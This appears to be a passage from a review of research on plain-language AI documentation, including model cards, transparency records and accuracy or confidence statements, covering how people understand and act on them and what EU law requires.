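A plain statement about a system can serve as background in an experiment only if participants understand it. Companies and governments have published similar documents for years, and researchers have tested some of them, along with single facts such as a model's accuracy. Most of these tests measured whether people trusted or followed the model, and few checked whether people understood what they had read.

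### Model cards, public records and labels

The best-known standard form is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). It is a page or two long. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists its nine sections, which cover the model's basic details, its purpose, the groups or conditions that can affect its performance, the performance measures, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and any remaining warnings and advice. On a card for the loan model, the groups might be applicants with short and long credit histories, and the results would include a separate error rate for each. Mitchell and colleagues intended the card for several kinds of reader, including developers, policymakers and people deciding whether to use a model.

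The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. Each record begins with a short description for the general public of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. A longer part for specialists covers the data, the risks, who is responsible and how staff use the tool's output.

Labels for consumers are shorter still. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes two. AI Nutrition Facts imitates a food label and covers topics including the type of model, what happens to users' data and whether people oversee the system. The Open Ethics Label imitates an energy label and covers the origin of the data and the algorithms behind a service.

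Many published model cards lack the facts that a plain system statement has to include. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 43 percent of the 74,970 models had a card, although these models accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Of the cards, 74 percent had a section on training, 17 percent on limitations and 15 percent on evaluation. Only 27 percent of the evaluation sections reported results, or about 4 percent of all cards. This figure is rough because a program sorted the text by topic and some cards may give results under other headings. Cards for the most popular models were more complete, and 47 of the top 100 had an evaluation section.

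*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes telling readers in plain language when information is missing, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards' default version is for regulators and other non-technical readers. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) complained that ordinary model cards fail such readers by using obscure terms and leaving out safety details.

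### Tests of whole documents

Bogucka and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of a short document. The document was a card listing a system's purpose and legal risk level, its benefits, its risks and how the operator reduces them, some technical details, and where to complain. The 235 participants read about a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a supermarket camera that reads licence plates. They got the card for one system and a longer report with the same content for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

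| | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card helped all three groups write better emails in less time, but a good email doesn't prove understanding. Emails scored higher if they mentioned risks and ways of reducing them, and the card lists these together, so someone could do well by copying them out. A quiz would have tested understanding more directly.

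Bogucka and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. Bracamonte and colleagues found that non-experts considered short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. Shen and colleagues redesigned tables of a model's right and wrong outputs, like the one for the lender's 1,000 past applicants. Non-experts understood the tables better when the labels used words from the situation and a flow chart showed the order in which to read the numbers.

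An experiment in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) suggests that one overall score can hide information readers need. Practitioners had to work out which part of an AI system was faulty. Nine of 11 succeeded with separate measures for different kinds of failure, compared with three of 11 with blended scores and four of 10 with no scores. The groups were tiny, but the result supports reporting where a system fails as well as how often.

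Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, gave all participants a seven-question quiz. They copied an IBM demonstration in which a bank's model refuses a loan to a customer called John, and a post-hoc explanation shows him which details fell outside the acceptable range. Half of the participants could also click on terms in the explanation to open short texts, which a program had assembled from about 60 web pages on credit and IBM's software. The other half could search the web instead. The quiz asked, for example, what kind of credit inquiry affects John's score and what problems the bank's technology is known to have.

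Among the 97 people whose answers counted, those with the added text got more questions right (p = 0.036). A randomly chosen person with the added text would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This evidence is modest because the p-value comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. People with the added text weren't more satisfied, and found their version more cumbersome.

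The experiment shows that people can learn facts about a system from nearby text. It doesn't show that such text can replace an explanation method, because both groups saw the post-hoc explanation. The experiment also included no questions about how often the model was wrong.

### What people do with a stated accuracy

Researchers have tested statements about a system's accuracy more thoroughly than other plain statements. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,793 online workers. For each case, the workers read about two people on a speed date and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 cases, they learned how many the model had got right, then did 20 more.

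In the first experiment, people responded sensibly but only roughly to a statement of the model's accuracy. Some read that the model had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of a large set of past cases, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. People who read 90 or 95 percent switched to the model's answer more often than the rest, while 60 or 70 percent had about the same effect as no figure.

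The stated accuracy mattered much less once people had learned that the model got 16 of the first 20 cases right. It accounted for 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched before they learned this, and 1.4 percent afterwards. This seems like an overreaction to 20 cases, because the result hardly helps to tell a model that is right 70 percent of the time from one that is right 90 percent of the time. The first has a 13 percent chance of getting exactly 16 out of 20, and the second has a 9 percent chance. However, people may have doubted that the cases used to measure the stated accuracy were like the ones in front of them.

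In the second experiment, some people learned that the model had got only 11 of 20 cases right. After that, it made no detectable difference whether they had read that the model was right 60 or 90 percent of the time. They had good reason to ignore the higher figure, since a model that is right 90 percent of the time would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases. A researcher who states a model's accuracy and also gives feedback should therefore choose cases on which the model does about as well as stated. Otherwise, participants may rightly stop believing the statement.

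People can also understand an accuracy figure and still not act on it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw no accuracy figure and got 54 percent of its final judgments right. A second group read that the system was 75 percent accurate and got 55 percent right. A third group also read a comparison with the reliability of French trains, weather forecasts or a vaccine, and got 48 percent right. Following all the advice would have given 70 percent.

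Some participants who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was already clear enough. Others didn't know how punctual French trains are, or distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts. He and colleagues suspect that people in all groups ignored good advice because they overestimated their own ability to judge loans. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants read that an AI was right about 76 percent of the time, but they were right only 49.8 percent of the time after seeing its answers, and 48.8 percent after also seeing explanations. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's when the two differed.

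The 75 percent figure in the loan experiment is close to the range in which Yin and colleagues found no effect, so the two results are consistent. Other results conflict with each other. For example, Lai and Tan found that people followed a model more often even when told that it was only 50 percent accurate, but in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later experiment on spotting deceptive reviews, an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase trust. The effect of stating a model's accuracy seems to depend on the task, the figure given, and how good people think they are at the task.

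### Confidence in a single output

A credit officer who knows that 80 of 200 refusals were wrong still doesn't know which ones to question. Many models can estimate how likely each output is to be right, which a system can show with each case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Half of the workers saw a sentence like "The model's prediction is correct 9 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

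These workers chose the model's prediction over their own more often than the others did when its confidence was above 80 percent, and about as often when it was lower. They used the information sensibly, but their decisions were no more accurate. The model was better than they were at every level of confidence, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so even when they knew a prediction was doubtful, they had nothing better to replace it with.

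In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied both the model's confidence and its accuracy in the speed-dating task, with 1,224 people. In one comparison, people who saw high confidence scores considered the predictions 7.2 points more likely to be right than people who saw low ones, but didn't reliably follow them more often. People switched to the model's answer 5.5 points more often when its stated accuracy was 90 percent instead of 60 percent. The accuracy people observed for themselves generally affected whether they followed the model more than its confidence did.

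The two experiments differ in design, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues showed each person a mixture of high and low scores. In the later experiment, each person saw either only scores above 80 percent or only scores below it. Someone who always sees high scores can't use them to decide which predictions to trust. The earlier design is closer to the real task for a study in which officers review individual refusals.

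Telling people that a system isn't confident doesn't always make them careful. In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and matched similar-looking animals. They accepted a system's wrong recommendations even on tasks they could usually do themselves, and even when told the system wasn't confident. All four kinds of information about the system that the researchers tried made people trust its recommendations more.

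*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when an AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The AI's certainty may not have been the cause, because the cases it is uncertain about may also be harder for people. Explanations made no difference to people's confidence.

### Why counts are easier than percentages

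Suppose an officer reads that 22 percent of applicants later miss payments, and that the loan model refuses 55 percent of those applicants and 10 percent of the others. To work out how likely a refused applicant is to miss payments, she has to multiply 0.22 by 0.55, which gives about 0.12, and 0.78 by 0.10, which gives about 0.08. Then she divides 0.12 by the sum and gets about 60 percent. Many people would answer 55 percent instead, because they confuse the chance that someone who misses payments is refused with the chance that someone who is refused misses payments.

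With counts, the reader sees that the model refused 200 people and that 120 of them later missed payments, so the answer is 120 out of 200. In the version with percentages, each percentage refers to a different group, and the reader has to work out how the groups overlap. The counts all come from the same 1,000 people and already show that overlap.

Psychologists have tested this mostly with medical problems, such as how likely someone with a positive test is to be ill. In a 2017 meta-analysis of these experiments, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 4 percent of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as percentages, and 24 percent when they were given as counts. Counts helped a lot, but about three quarters of people still failed. A plain system statement should therefore give the counts readers need, here the 120 and the 200, instead of expecting readers to derive them.

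Rewriting a single percentage as "5 out of 10" is a smaller change, since there are no overlapping groups. According to Bogucka and colleagues, it still helps people who are less comfortable with numbers. When Lai and Tan added such a count to their false claim of 50 percent accuracy, people followed the model about 10 percent less often, or roughly as often as people who were shown no accuracy figure. But someone who believed a model was no better than a coin toss should ignore it completely, so even this group may not have fully understood the claim.

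Readers also need to know what a number means for their decision. Broniatowski reviews evidence that people remember both a precise figure and a simple "gist" of it, and tend to decide using the gist. For example, someone planning a day at the beach may reduce a forecast to "essentially no chance of rain". People differ in how well they derive the gist from the figure. Two officers could both remember "120 of 200", but one might conclude that refusals are usually right and the other that they are often wrong. Both conclusions are correct, but the second officer will probably check more files.

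### Are plain statements better supported than explanation methods?

The evidence that plain statements improve decisions is no stronger than the evidence for explanation methods. In Lai and Tan's study, telling people that the model was 87 percent accurate helped them a lot, but the model was so much better than they were that almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. When the gap between people and the model was smaller, stating its accuracy or confidence left their decisions about as accurate as before.

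The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They recruited nine more people, who saw SHAP figures instead of confidence scores. These people followed the model about equally often whether it was confident or not, while people who saw the scores followed it more often when it was confident. With nine people in each group, this is only weak evidence that the plain statement of confidence worked better. Neither group made more accurate decisions than people who saw just the prediction.

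In two large experiments with the same task, the first of them preregistered, people followed a model more often when its stated accuracy was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Few comparisons of explanation methods have held up in a second experiment of that size. But people can follow a model more often without understanding how often it fails, and none of these studies tested a complete plain statement about a system.

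The main advantage of plain statements is their simplicity, which also makes it easy to check whether people understand them. A researcher could ask participants how many of the 200 refused applicants did not miss payments, and what information about late payments the system lacks. Wang and colleagues made people pass a quiz of this kind before they could continue. With SHAP figures, a researcher can check whether people read the chart correctly, but often can't be sure that the chart describes the model correctly.

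### What the law requires

European law requires different information for different readers. The EU AI Act classes most systems for judging whether people are creditworthy as high-risk. Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A plain system statement contains a small part of this information.

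EU data protection law also entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved." In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in an Austrian case, C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to get a result from their data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

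Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, unless other EU law already provides that right. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties in Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems like credit scoring. The Commission's original proposal for a delay covered the part of the Act that contains Article 13 and the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different part, so it is less clear whether people can already rely on it. The data protection right in the Austrian case applies now.

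A general statement would not satisfy a right to an explanation of one decision. An applicant who reads that the lender's model uses income, debts and late payments, and that 80 of 200 refusals were wrong, still doesn't know why the lender refused her. The lender could tell her without SHAP or LIME by running her application again with lower debts and reporting that she would have received the loan if she had owed $9,000 instead of $18,000.
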